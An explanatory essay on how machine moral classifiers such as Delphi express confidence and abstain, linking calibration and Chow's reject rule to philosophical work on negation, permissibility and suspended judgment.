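# Selective prediction and abstention in machine moral classifiers

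## Moral classifiers, confidence and abstention

A moral classifier is a program that takes a written description of an action and labels it, for example as "wrong" or "acceptable". Developers usually gather descriptions of actions, ask people to judge each one, and train a language model to reproduce the answers, rather than writing moral rules into the program. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe Delphi, a much-discussed classifier they trained on 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi classifies "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. On descriptions outside its training data, its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time.

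Some classifiers can also decline to answer, which machine-learning researchers call selective prediction. A rule called the reject option lets the program return no verdict on some inputs, usually those where its confidence falls below a set minimum. Researchers then count errors only on the inputs it does answer. The meaning of an abstention is fairly clear when the task is to name the animal in a photograph, but much less clear when the question is whether somebody acted wrongly. The first difficulty is establishing what the program's confidence scores measure.

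### From scores to a verdict

Suppose the input is "skipping a friend's birthday dinner to finish some work" and the classifier has two labels, "wrong" and "acceptable". The last layer of the network gives each label a score, which can be any number, here 1.4 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable". A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

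p(wrong) = e^1.4 / (e^1.4 + e^0) = 4.06 / 5.06 ≈ 0.80

If the classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 0.80, "acceptable" gets the remaining 0.20. The program prints the label with the larger probability, and that probability is its confidence in the verdict. Because the two probabilities must add up to one, lowering one raises the other by the same amount. The classifier therefore cannot show that neither label has support, and it always favours one of them unless they are exactly tied.

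A classifier's confidence is useful only if it matches how often the classifier is correct, a property called calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the textbook example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. For a moral classifier, a correct verdict is one that matches the reference label, the answer that its developers treat as correct. If only 65 of the 100 verdicts match, the classifier is overconfident by 0.15. To get one figure for a whole system, researchers sort its verdicts into bands of confidence, measure the gap in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. This average, the expected calibration error, describes a batch of verdicts and doesn't show whether any single verdict matches its label.

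Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident, and that temperature scaling, which takes very little computation, corrected this well on most of their datasets. The method divides every score by one constant before the softmax. In the birthday case, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence in "wrong" from 0.80 to 0.67. The favoured label is still "wrong", because dividing both scores by the same positive number can't change which is larger. But if the developer has set the minimum confidence at 0.75, the classifier now prints a blank instead of a verdict, even though the facts of the dinner are the same.

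### Correct by whose standard

Calibration compares verdicts with reference labels, and for moral questions those labels usually come from a vote. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people judge each of 500 items drawn from an ethics benchmark and used the majority answer as the reference. They describe it as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". Three commercial language models matched the majority on 88 to 89% of the items, and the annotators' agreement with one another was also about 88%. These scores measure how closely a model matches a small panel of people, not whether the panel was right. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that anyone who scores a model on ethics tacitly assumes that there are moral facts to score it against, and experts dispute whether such facts exist.

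A developer can avoid that dispute by claiming less. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate two tasks that evaluations often conflate. The descriptive task is to predict how a given population's judgments on a given moral question would be distributed. The normative task is to derive a judgment from the principles of a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and the relevant features of the case, with a valid justification. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A model could predict opinion about the birthday dinner perfectly but be unable to produce a sound argument about promises, or it could argue soundly from a theory to a conclusion that most people reject.

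The same 500-item study provides some evidence of this gap. When annotators and models called an everyday action wrong, they picked their reasons from a list of ten principles, including harm, promise-keeping and respect. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, people and models overlapped at 0.35. That is low, but people overlapped with one another at only 0.42, so the models' reasons were not much further from a given person's than another person's were.

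Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive, saying they designed it to predict people's judgments and not to prescribe a "moral truth". An earlier preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), defends the same position against critics. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) reject it in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, arguing that a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, so a program that issues such judgments is normative whatever its makers intended. They add that such a program can only mimic the population behind its data.

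Both sides have a point, because one is looking at Delphi's training and the other at its output. The training is descriptive, since a verdict counts as correct only if it matches people's answers. The wording of the output is normative, since a user reads "it's wrong" without the qualification "according to most of the Americans we asked". Abstentions are ambiguous in the same way. When a descriptive predictor gives no answer, it means at most that the program could not predict people's judgments with enough confidence, not that the moral question is open.

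Majority labels also make calibration scores misleading when people disagree. If 70 out of 100 people call skipping the dinner wrong, a classifier that reproduces this split exactly will give "wrong" a probability of 0.70. Its verdict matches the majority label and counts as correct, as does its verdict on every other item with the same split. The classifier is then right 100% of the time at a confidence of 0.70, and the standard test penalizes it by 0.30 for underconfidence. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using a language task in which 100 people per item judged how one sentence affects the truth of another. A perfect copy of the human votes had a calibration error of 0.25, while an ordinary trained model that matched the votes much less closely had a lower error of 0.14.

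Adjusting a classifier's confidence to match majority labels can make it match the full distribution of labels less well. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which one cluster of inputs had labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on the majority labels cut the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against labels drawn from the full split from 6.26% to 9.64%.

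A confidence of 0.7 in "wrong" can mean a 70% chance that the majority says "wrong", or that 70% of people say it. Developers who train and calibrate on majority labels are aiming for the first meaning, but a reader could easily assume the second. Neither meaning is the probability that the action is wrong.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A low confidence score can also have different causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but further study, such as checking a dictionary, can settle only the question about the word. Uncertainty from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty from chance, as with the coin, is called aleatoric. Aleatoric uncertainty can be high even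 when epistemic uncertainty is low. In an example they borrow, a weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) applies the distinction to moral labels, with disagreement among annotators replacing the randomness of the coin. A classifier's softmax might give the birthday dinner 0.52 because its training data contain many similar cases on which people split evenly, and give an unfamiliar ritual obligation the same score because those data contain nothing like it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if a system has to answer regardless, but does matter once it can refuse or delay. Abstaining out of ignorance is a reason to find out more, whereas there may be nothing further to look up when the cause is disagreement among annotators.

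Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance are harder to separate in practice than in the coin example. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some ignorance can be reduced only with data from a different source. Delphi's answer about eating with the left hand in India is a plausible example. It said this is normal, although people there consider it unclean, and another million judgments from American crowdworkers would probably not have helped. Some of the disagreement that looks random in pooled labels also becomes predictable once a model has information about who is judging. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) worked with tweets that 23 annotators had labelled for the moral values the tweets express. Adding a component that learned each annotator's habits raised the model's score at predicting individual labels from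 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100.

A crowd can split 52 to 48 on a moral question without anyone withholding judgment, so an even split isn't necessarily a sign of indecision. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal dilemmas from Reddit and measured separately how evenly people split and how certain each side sounded. Everyone counted had taken a side, and when the split was nearly even, the smaller side was sometimes the more certain one.

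A moral classifier's low confidence is poor evidence that an action is controversial, and a classifier can be confident about an action that people dispute. The best evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared eight of them with groups of human raters and found only weak to moderate correlations, between 0.24 and 0.55, between a model's uncertainty and human disagreement. On half of the photographs of objects and a third of the photographs of faces, all eight models chose the same label but the raters did not. The figure for objects somewhat overstates the disagreement, since one dissenter among some fifty raters was enough to make a photograph count as disputed, but the correlations don't have that weakness. For text, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that language models' uncertainty in content moderation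 does not fully match that of people.

### What an abstention leaves open

Abstention, in the broad sense, is any output that gives no verdict, whatever the cause. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, includes responses that express a lack of knowledge or certainty, refusals because an answer could do harm, and responses that present several perspectives without favouring one. A system that outputs only "no answer" does not distinguish between these cases.

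If the scores in the birthday dinner example were changed to 0.08 for "wrong" and 0 for "acceptable", the softmax would give "wrong" 0.52. That is below the minimum confidence of 0.75, so the program would print "no answer". Would it have withheld judgment, meaning that it considered the action and took no side, or would it hold a weak verdict of "wrong" that it does not report?

It is easy to argue that an abstaining classifier has a hidden verdict, because the same program with the same scores would print "wrong" if its minimum confidence were lowered to 0.5. A model's confidence can similarly guide abstention without a stated cut-off. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o could decline questions that had right and wrong answers. Its confidence was a much stronger predictor of when it declined than the difficulty of the question,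 with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of the other predictors.

On the other hand, a score of 0.52 is hardly a view, since a person who leaned 52 to 48 towards "wrong" would normally say that they hadn't made up their mind, and nobody would accuse them of hiding anything. And if the score is a forecast of how people would vote, a slight lean in it is not obviously a lean about the action. Much depends on distinguishing three things that people conflate in ordinary speech: not judging an action wrong, judging it permissible, and withholding judgment.

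If users read "no answer" as "this is fine", they will treat an act as permitted when the classifier, if it leaned either way, leaned towards "wrong". People do make similar inferences from silence. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that when some false news headlines carried a fact-checkers' warning, readers judged the false headlines without one to be more accurate than readers did when no headlines carried warnings.

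## Not judging wrong, judging permissible, and withholding judgment

Someone who does not think an action wrong may think it permissible, or may have no view about it at all. Much of the philosophical work on this difference comes from a dispute about the word "not", which Nicholas Unwin started in 1999. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, presents Unwin's argument through the opinions of a man called Jon. With stealing in place of Schroeder's example of murder, "Jon thinks that stealing is wrong" can take a "not" in three places:

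- Jon does not think that stealing is wrong.
- Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong.
- Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong.

If Jon merely does not think that stealing is wrong, he may be undecided or may never have considered the question. If he thinks that stealing is not wrong, he thinks it is permissible. If he thinks that not stealing is wrong, he thinks that people have to steal.

Schwartz and Hom (2014) call these states concentric in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*. A consistent person who thinks stealing is obligatory also thinks it is permissible, and one who thinks it is permissible does not think it is wrong, but the reverse does not hold in either case. This pattern depends on some actions being neither required nor forbidden. For a strict utilitarian, every action either maximizes welfare and is required or fails to and is forbidden, so judging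 an action permissible amounts to judging it obligatory.

Cognitivists hold that to think stealing is wrong is to have a belief about stealing, like the belief that it is common. If they are right, the three sentences about Jon are no harder to explain than sentences about any other belief. Expressivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs of this kind. They hold that to think stealing is wrong is to have an attitude closer to desire, usually called disapproval, and that "stealing is wrong" expresses this attitude. In *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Incurvati and Schlöder list the attractions of expressivism: it connects moral judgment with motivation, makes sense of moral disagreement, and avoids the metaphysics of moral facts.

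Expressivists translate "Jon thinks that stealing is wrong" as "Jon disapproves of stealing", which has only two places for a "not". Jon can fail to disapprove of stealing, or he can disapprove of not stealing. Because "disapproves" replaces both "thinks" and "is wrong", there is no longer a place for a "not" between them, so "Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong" has no translation.

Expressivists face a problem whether they explain thinking stealing permissible as failing to disapprove of stealing or as disapproving of not stealing. On the first account, everyone who has never considered the matter thinks stealing permissible. On the second, anyone who thinks stealing permissible must also think it required.

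Schroeder proves that judging something permissible can't be a matter of disapproving of something else. The proof relies on how expressivists explain contradiction. They say that "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is not wrong" contradict each other because the sentences express states of mind that clash. They can't say that the sentences describe the world in incompatible ways, because on their view neither sentence describes the world. Schroeder calls an attitude inconsistency-transmitting if holding it toward incompatible things is inconsistent. Belief and intention are both like this. For example, it is inconsistent to intend to go out tonight and also intend to stay in, but it is not inconsistent to wonder about both. Schroeder allows expressivists to assume that disapproval is inconsistency-transmitting too.

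Suppose, then, that "stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some action x. This disapproval clashes with disapproval of stealing only if x is incompatible with stealing. Likewise, "not stealing is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some action y that is incompatible with not stealing. Anyone who does x is not stealing, and anyone who does y is stealing, so x and y are incompatible. Disapproving of x therefore clashes with disapproving of y, and nobody can consistently think both that stealing is not wrong and that not stealing is not wrong. The same would hold for every other action, yet people think that most of what they do, such as whistling, is neither wrong to do nor wrong not to do.

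### Being for

Schroeder's repair models disapproval on ordinary belief. Believing that grass is green has two parts, the general attitude of belief and the property of being green, and "not" can go between them to give the belief that grass is not green. If believing-green were instead a single attitude with no parts, Jon could believe-green grass or fail to, but neither would amount to thinking that grass is not green. That thought would require a second attitude, believing-not-green, and we could not explain why the two conflicted. Schroeder concludes that disapproval must have parts as well.

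Schroeder's two parts are a very general positive attitude, which he calls being for, and a relation that can be described without moral words, such as blaming people for something. The parts can't be belief and wrongness, since that would be cognitivism again. Someone who is for a thing tends to do it, other things being equal. To think that stealing is wrong is to be for blaming people for stealing, and to think that it is not wrong is to be for not blaming people for stealing. Avoiding would serve as well as blaming.

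| What Jon thinks | As disapproval | As being for |
|---|---|---|
| Jon thinks that stealing is wrong. | Jon disapproves of stealing. | Jon is for blaming for stealing. |
| Jon does not think that stealing is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of stealing. | Jon is not for blaming for stealing. |
| Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong. | No translation | Jon is for not blaming for stealing. |
| Jon thinks that not stealing is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not stealing. | Jon is for blaming for not stealing. |

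The added structure also explains why "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is not wrong" contradict each other. Nobody can both blame and not blame people for stealing, so if being for is inconsistency-transmitting, being for blaming them clashes with being for not blaming them, for the same reason that two incompatible intentions clash. Jon can also withhold judgment, in which case he is neither for blaming people for stealing nor for not blaming them.

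The same method handles longer sentences. Schroeder tests it on an argument from Peter Geach, whose criticisms have troubled expressivists since the 1960s. The premises are that lying is wrong, and that if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong. The conclusion is that getting your little brother to lie is wrong. Someone who accepts the first premise is for blaming for lying. The second premise amounts to "either lying is not wrong or getting your little brother to lie is wrong", so someone who accepts it is for either not blaming for lying or blaming for getting him to lie. Someone who rejects the conclusion is for not blaming for getting him to lie. No one could do all three, so accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion is inconsistent, as it should be for a valid argument.

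All this depends on the attitude Schroeder calls being for. *Expression and Guidance in Schroeder's Expressivist Semantics* points out that being for is a theoretical posit, justified only by what it explains, and that Schroeder does not identify it with any familiar attitude. The paper also poses a dilemma. Either people can disagree or reason validly in ways that no sentence of their language can express, or expressivism loses its simple explanation of how judgments about what it makes sense to do guide action.

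Sentences that mix moral and ordinary words raise a larger problem. Nobody can consistently accept "stealing is wrong or the sky is blue" and deny both halves. Schroeder's way of explaining this requires all the sentences involved to express the same attitude, so "the sky is blue" must also express being for something. Mabrito explains the difficulty in a review of Schroeder's book *Being For*. Schroeder first proposes that believing that the sky is blue is being for proceeding as if it is blue. By his rule for "not", "the sky is not blue" then expresses being for not proceeding as if it is blue. But a person with no idea of the sky's colour could also be for not proceeding as if it were blue, so this attitude is not the belief that the sky isn't blue. The theory therefore distinguishes denial from having no view in moral judgment, but fails to do so in ordinary belief.

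Schroeder avoids this result by replacing single attitudes with pairs of attitudes. Mabrito reports that this more complicated theory has serious problems with tense, words such as "might", and the word "most". Schroeder, who is not an expressivist, takes these failures as a reason to doubt expressivism in general.

Mabrito also has a worry about indecision. Suppose someone is sure that either stealing or murder is wrong but hasn't decided which. According to Schroeder's rules, this person is for "blaming for stealing or blaming for murder". That sounds more like someone who wants people to be blamed for one of the two acts and doesn't mind which.

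### Other ways to make room for permission

Many expressivists add a second attitude, tolerance. On their view, if Jon thinks that stealing is not wrong, he tolerates it, and nobody can consistently tolerate and disapprove of the same thing. Schroeder objects that this assumes the two attitudes are inconsistent instead of explaining why. He compares it to holding that permissibility and impermissibility are two unrelated properties and then claiming that nothing could have both. Two attitudes would not be enough either. "Stealing is wrong and lying is wrong" expresses neither disapproval nor tolerance, so it needs a new attitude, its negation needs another, and so on without end.

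Shiller, in *A Primitive Solution to the Negation Problem*, replies that expressivists don't owe a deeper explanation of why tolerance and disapproval clash. Part of the clash is psychological, since people seldom tolerate and disapprove of the same thing at once, and feel pressure to give up one attitude when they do. Conflicting with disapproval is part of what makes an attitude tolerance, just as combining with desires to produce intentions is part of what makes a state a belief. The rest of the clash is a norm against holding both attitudes. A thoroughgoing expressivist can take this norm as basic, because on that view judgments about how people should think also express attitudes.

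Schroeder's complaint is weaker if different attitudes towards the same thing often conflict. Believing something conflicts with wondering whether it is true, and Baker and Woods give further examples in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*. Mabrito sketches an explanation on which attitudes have aims, and two attitudes are inconsistent if their aims can't both be met. Disapproval of stealing might aim to bring about blame for stealing, and tolerance of stealing might aim not to. This explains the conflict, but only by giving tolerance and disapproval an inner structure much like the one Schroeder proposed. Anyone willing to leave the conflict unexplained can treat tolerance as having no inner structure, and it will distinguish judging something permissible from having no view just as well.

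Schwartz and Hom keep a single attitude, approval, and add the extra structure to what is approved of. On their analysis, to think that George is required to give to charity is to approve of his giving whatever he happens to want. To think it permissible is to approve of it for some arrangement of his desires, and to think it forbidden is to approve of it for none. A "not" can then go in front of "whatever he happens to want". They find similar structure in nonmoral words. If loving tennis is liking everything about it, "Sally doesn't *love* tennis" leaves open whether she quite likes it or can't stand it.

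Schwartz and Hom also answer the suggestion that permitting something is just neither approving nor disapproving of it. Someone who thinks that George may wear high heels approves of his wearing them if he wants to, and of his not wearing them if he doesn't. A person who withholds approval in either case has not permitted both options, and must be either against one of them or agnostic. This seems right about permission, but the appeal to approval is less convincing. A person can think that being rude is not wrong without approving of it, even in someone who wants to be rude. The analysis also seems to make heroism compulsory, since people may approve of a soldier's throwing herself on a grenade whether or not she wants to. Schwartz and Hom see this problem, and suggest that such acts may be required in a wide sense.

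Allan Gibbard and James Dreier, whose proposals Schroeder examines, model moral judgment on planning. Gibbard imagines planners who have made up their minds about every possible choice, and represents a judgment by the set of planners who agree with it. "Stealing is not wrong" is represented by all the planners who are not in the set for "stealing is wrong." But Gibbard's planners are never neutral, so one who does not reject stealing must plan to steal, and judging stealing permissible again amounts to judging it obligatory. Dreier lets planners rank options equally. An action is then permissible if no alternative ranks above it, so stealing and not stealing are both permissible if they tie for first place. A planner who ranks them equally has decided that the choice doesn't matter, whereas an undecided person has not ranked them at all.

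The difference between a tie and a missing ranking is easy to miss in behaviour. Someone who ranks two routes home equally and someone who has never compared them may both take whichever comes first. A small advantage, such as a bakery on one route, should decide the matter for the first person, but not necessarily for the second. Dreier concedes that expressivists may have to explain this difference before they can use it. Schroeder adds that the proposal still assumes that ruling an action out clashes with being indifferent about it.

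According to Incurvati and Schlöder, answering "yes", "no" or "perhaps" to a question such as "Is it the case that stealing is wrong?" expresses the basic attitude of assent, dissent or weak assent. Saying "no" to a claim can be weaker than asserting its opposite. In their example, Alice says that X or Y will win an election, and Bob answers, "No! X or Y or Z will win." Bob rejects Alice's claim without asserting that X and Y will both lose. If Z then drops out, he can come to agree with her without changing his mind.

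On this account, "stealing is not wrong" expresses a stable dissent, which Jon can give up only by changing his mind, and "stealing might not be wrong" expresses a dissent that new information could undo. No separate attitude of tolerance is necessary. The account also allows Jon to express withheld judgment by answering "perhaps" both when someone asks whether stealing is wrong and when they ask whether it is not wrong.

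In *Getting Noncognitivism out of the Woods*, Schroeder argues that theories that start from speech acts have to solve the problem twice, because philosophers need to explain what it is to *think* that stealing is not wrong as well as what it is to say so. He was replying to Andrew Alwood, and the objection has less force against Incurvati and Schlöder, who link each speech act to an attitude. They do have to treat the clash between assent and dissent as basic. They reply that Schroeder needs a basic assumption too, since he does not explain why it is inconsistent to believe two incompatible claims but not to wonder about both.

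Expressivists disagree about which of these accounts is best, but on all of them, judging an action permissible means taking a view of it. Most of the accounts treat withholding judgment as not judging an action either wrong or permissible. Sinclair (2011), in *Moral Expressivism and Sentential Negation*, divides people who withhold judgment into two groups. Agnostics hold that there can be no sufficient reason to decide either way. Everyone else without an opinion is "indifferent", including both people who have never considered the matter and people who have thought about it for days but have not yet found sufficient reason to decide.

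### Suspending judgment as an attitude

Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues that suspending judgment always requires more than lacking a belief. Cavemen had no beliefs about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it. Rocks, as McGrath observes in *Being Neutral*, also lack beliefs without being agnostic.

Suspending judgment takes more than considering a question and having no belief about the answer. Friedman asks her readers whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. One reader sees that he has no evidence and suspends judgment. Another starts to work out the answer but is interrupted and forgets about it. Both have considered the question and neither has a belief about the answer, but only the first has suspended judgment.

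Suspending judgment seems to require more than resisting belief. Someone terrified of spiders may refuse to form any belief about how well spiders see, to avoid thinking about them, and this is not a position on spiders' eyesight. Friedman also considers the proposal that a person suspends judgment if they lack a belief because of the state of their evidence. Suppose someone is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to find out whether Martians exist, and NASA then announces a test that could settle it. They have lost their reason for having no belief, but they do not stop being agnostic at that moment.

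Friedman concludes that suspending judgment requires an attitude that represents the person's indecision, or simply is that indecision. The indecision need not be perfectly balanced. Someone can favour one answer and still have suspended judgment, because they have not decided that it is true. (How expressivists can account for degrees of moral confidence is a separate problem.)

Applied to moral questions, this argument leaves a gap in Schroeder's theory that his opponents can reasonably count in their favour. Someone who has suspended judgment about stealing is neither for blaming thieves nor for not blaming them, but the same is true of someone who has forgotten the question. Suspending judgment can't consist in being for something between blaming and not blaming, because there is nothing between them. It might consist in being for something else, such as leaving the question open, but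 a person could do that and still blame thieves, so this wouldn't explain why suspending judgment clashes with thinking stealing wrong. If suspension is a separate attitude, it clashes with moral judgment as tolerance clashes with disapproval, which is the kind of conflict Schroeder wanted expressivists to avoid.

*Friedman on suspended judgment* (2020), a reply to Friedman, tries to define suspension in terms of more familiar states. On its tentative account, a person suspends judgment about a claim if she neither believes nor disbelieves it, believes that she does neither, and intends to judge the claim true or false. The reader with the leaking shower does not qualify, since he has dropped the question. But requiring the intention seems too strict, because the reader who saw that he had no evidence can suspend judgment about the jury without planning to settle the matter. If the account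 dropped that requirement, the distracted reader could suspend judgment later that day merely by noticing that he had no opinion. Even if the account can deal with these cases, the paper accepts that suspension involves more than a missing belief, and disputes only whether the extra ingredient is a distinct kind of attitude.

Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, challenges the common assumption that suspending judgment requires neutrality. Flamini describes a kind of suspension that is a mental act compatible with believing something about the question. For example, a judge who privately believes that the accused is guilty might suspend judgment until the defence has spoken. One could equally say that the judge has made up her mind and is declining to act on her belief, which is different from being undecided.

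The four people in the table below have different attitudes to skipping a friend's birthday dinner. "She does not think it wrong" is true of all except the one who judges it wrong. Someone who started to consider the question and then forgot it would have the same three answers as the person who never considered it.

| State | For blaming? | For not blaming? | Suspended judgment? | What the person might say |
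|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | No | No | "It's wrong to skip it." |
| Permissible | No | Yes | No | "There's nothing wrong with skipping it." |
| Considered and withheld | No | No | Yes | "I've thought about it, and I can't decide whether it's wrong." |
| Never considered | No | No | No | "I've never thought about it." |

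## A reject option added to a right-or-wrong classifier

A classifier whose only labels are "wrong" and "permissible" has no output for someone who has thought about a case and can't decide, or for someone who has never thought about it. A reject option adds a third output, a blank. The meaning of the blank depends partly on the examples used to train the classifier on the other two.

### Learning from uncontested cases

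One source of such examples is ETHICS, a collection of labelled scenarios that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). The part on commonsense morality consists of first-person accounts, and the task is to predict whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. Crowdworkers wrote the short accounts and other workers relabelled them. The researchers kept an account only if at least four out of five agreed. The longer accounts come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers kept only posts on which at least 95% of voters agreed.

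The two labels are "clearly wrong" and "not clearly wrong". "Not clearly wrong" is weaker than "permissible", since it also covers actions that nobody can make up their mind about. The difference rarely shows in the filtered data, because the filters removed most of the actions that people disagree about. People find nearly all the remaining "not clearly wrong" actions acceptable, so a developer who displays that label as "permissible" will seldom mislead anyone about actions like these. But if a user enters a disputed action and the classifier labels it "not clearly wrong", the display will call it "permissible" even though the label only means that it isn't clearly wrong.

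The filters also affect confidence. Training penalizes the network for any probability it gives to the label marked incorrect, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. If the birthday dinner had split the crowd 52 to 48, the researchers would have discarded it, along with the other examples for which a probability near the middle would be right. When a user later enters a disputed action, the score depends on which uncontested examples the description resembles. Skipping the dinner might get 0.95 for "wrong" because it resembles accounts of letting friends down, or 0.05 because it resembles accounts of working hard. It could also score near 0.5 if the resemblances balance, but training doesn't connect such a score with disagreement among people.

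*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* reports a test of whether models' uncertainty can separate contested accounts from clear ones. The researchers collected about 1,000 contested accounts, left them unlabelled, and measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested account gets a more uncertain score than a randomly chosen clear one. The models scored between 56% and 69%, where guessing would score 50%. A developer who rejects uncertain inputs will therefore still get verdicts on many disputed actions and reject many clear ones. Newer networks may do better than these 2020 models, but labels that leave out the disputed cases give them little help.

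### Deriving the thresholds from costs

In the 1950s, while working on character recognition, C. K. Chow found a way to decide how low a machine's confidence should be before it declines to answer. His method assigns a loss to each outcome, such as 0 for a correct verdict, 1 for an incorrect one, and c for abstaining. If the favoured label has probability m, giving that label has an expected loss of 1 − m. Abstaining therefore has the lower expected loss whenever c < 1 − m, or equivalently m < 1 − c.

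This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so the classifier prints a verdict only if its confidence is above 0.8. The minimum confidence of 0.75 in the birthday dinner example implies that c is 0.25. If c were above 0.5, a classifier with two labels would never abstain, because even a coin flip has an expected loss of only 0.5.

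Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate at each threshold. If raising the minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.81 makes the classifier abstain on 100 more cases, about 20 of its verdicts on them would have been wrong. If the probabilities are accurate, this estimate doesn't require checking the 100 cases against their labels.

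It is rarely sensible to treat the two kinds of error alike when the verdicts are moral. Suppose that calling a wrong act permissible costs 5, calling a permissible act wrong costs 1, and abstaining costs 0.5. If p is the probability of "wrong", the expected costs are:

- 5p for printing "permissible"
- 1 − p for printing "wrong"
- 0.5 for printing a blank

The expected loss is 5p for "permissible", 1 − p for "wrong" and 0.5 for a blank. "Permissible" therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.1, "wrong" when p is above 0.5, and a blank when p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

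| p | Cost of "permissible" | Cost of "wrong" | Cost of a blank | Output | Output without a reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | "Permissible" | "Permissible" |
| 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.50 | Blank | "Permissible" |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Blank | "Wrong" |
| 0.52 | 2.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 | "Wrong" | "Wrong" |

All the blanks in this system fall on acts the classifier rates more likely permissible than wrong. The birthday dinner, at 0.52, got a blank when the minimum confidence was 0.75 but now gets "wrong". If the developer thought false accusations were the worse mistake and swapped the 5 and the 1, the blanks would fall between 0.5 and 0.9, on acts rated more likely wrong. A user who doesn't know the costs can't tell from a blank which of the two the classifier considers more likely.

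Unequal costs also make it harder to identify the hidden verdict. At a p of 0.3, the more probable label is "permissible". But if the developer removed the reject option and kept the costs, the system would print "wrong", because that label has an expected cost of 0.7, compared with 1.5 for "permissible". This forced choice switches from "permissible" to "wrong" at a p of 1/6, so between 1/6 and 0.5 the two candidates for the hidden verdict contradict each other. The more probable label seems the better candidate, since the costs concern what it is prudent to print, not whether the act was wrong. It is an odd verdict, though, because the system would never print it in this range, however high the cost of abstaining.

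The numbers 5, 1 and 0.5 are also moral judgments, made by the developer, and they are hard to justify precisely. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask readers to imagine setting such penalties for an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver. A developer can avoid specifying a penalty for abstaining by setting a maximum error rate and answering as many inputs as possible, or by setting the share of inputs to answer and making as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the classifier chooses the verdict with the lowest expected penalty and abstains if that penalty is above some threshold. So a developer who asks for answers on 80% of inputs still implicitly sets a penalty for abstaining.

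All of this assumes that the probabilities are right, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice. If the network outputs a p of 0.08 when the correct value is 0.15, the system prints "permissible" at an expected loss of 0.75, although abstaining would have a loss of only 0.5. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and that a separate threshold for each label can do better. For a classifier trained on ETHICS, the probabilities are likely to be least accurate on contested actions, where a reject option would be most useful.

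### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe the purpose of a reject option as trading coverage for accuracy. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

coverage = inputs answered / all inputs

selective risk = errors among the inputs answered / inputs answered

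Suppose a moral classifier judges 1,000 actions and 100 of its verdicts differ from the reference labels. The developer then sets a threshold that rejects 200 actions, including 60 that the classifier got wrong. The classifier now judges 800 actions and makes 40 errors, so its coverage is 80% and its selective risk has fallen from 10% to 5%.

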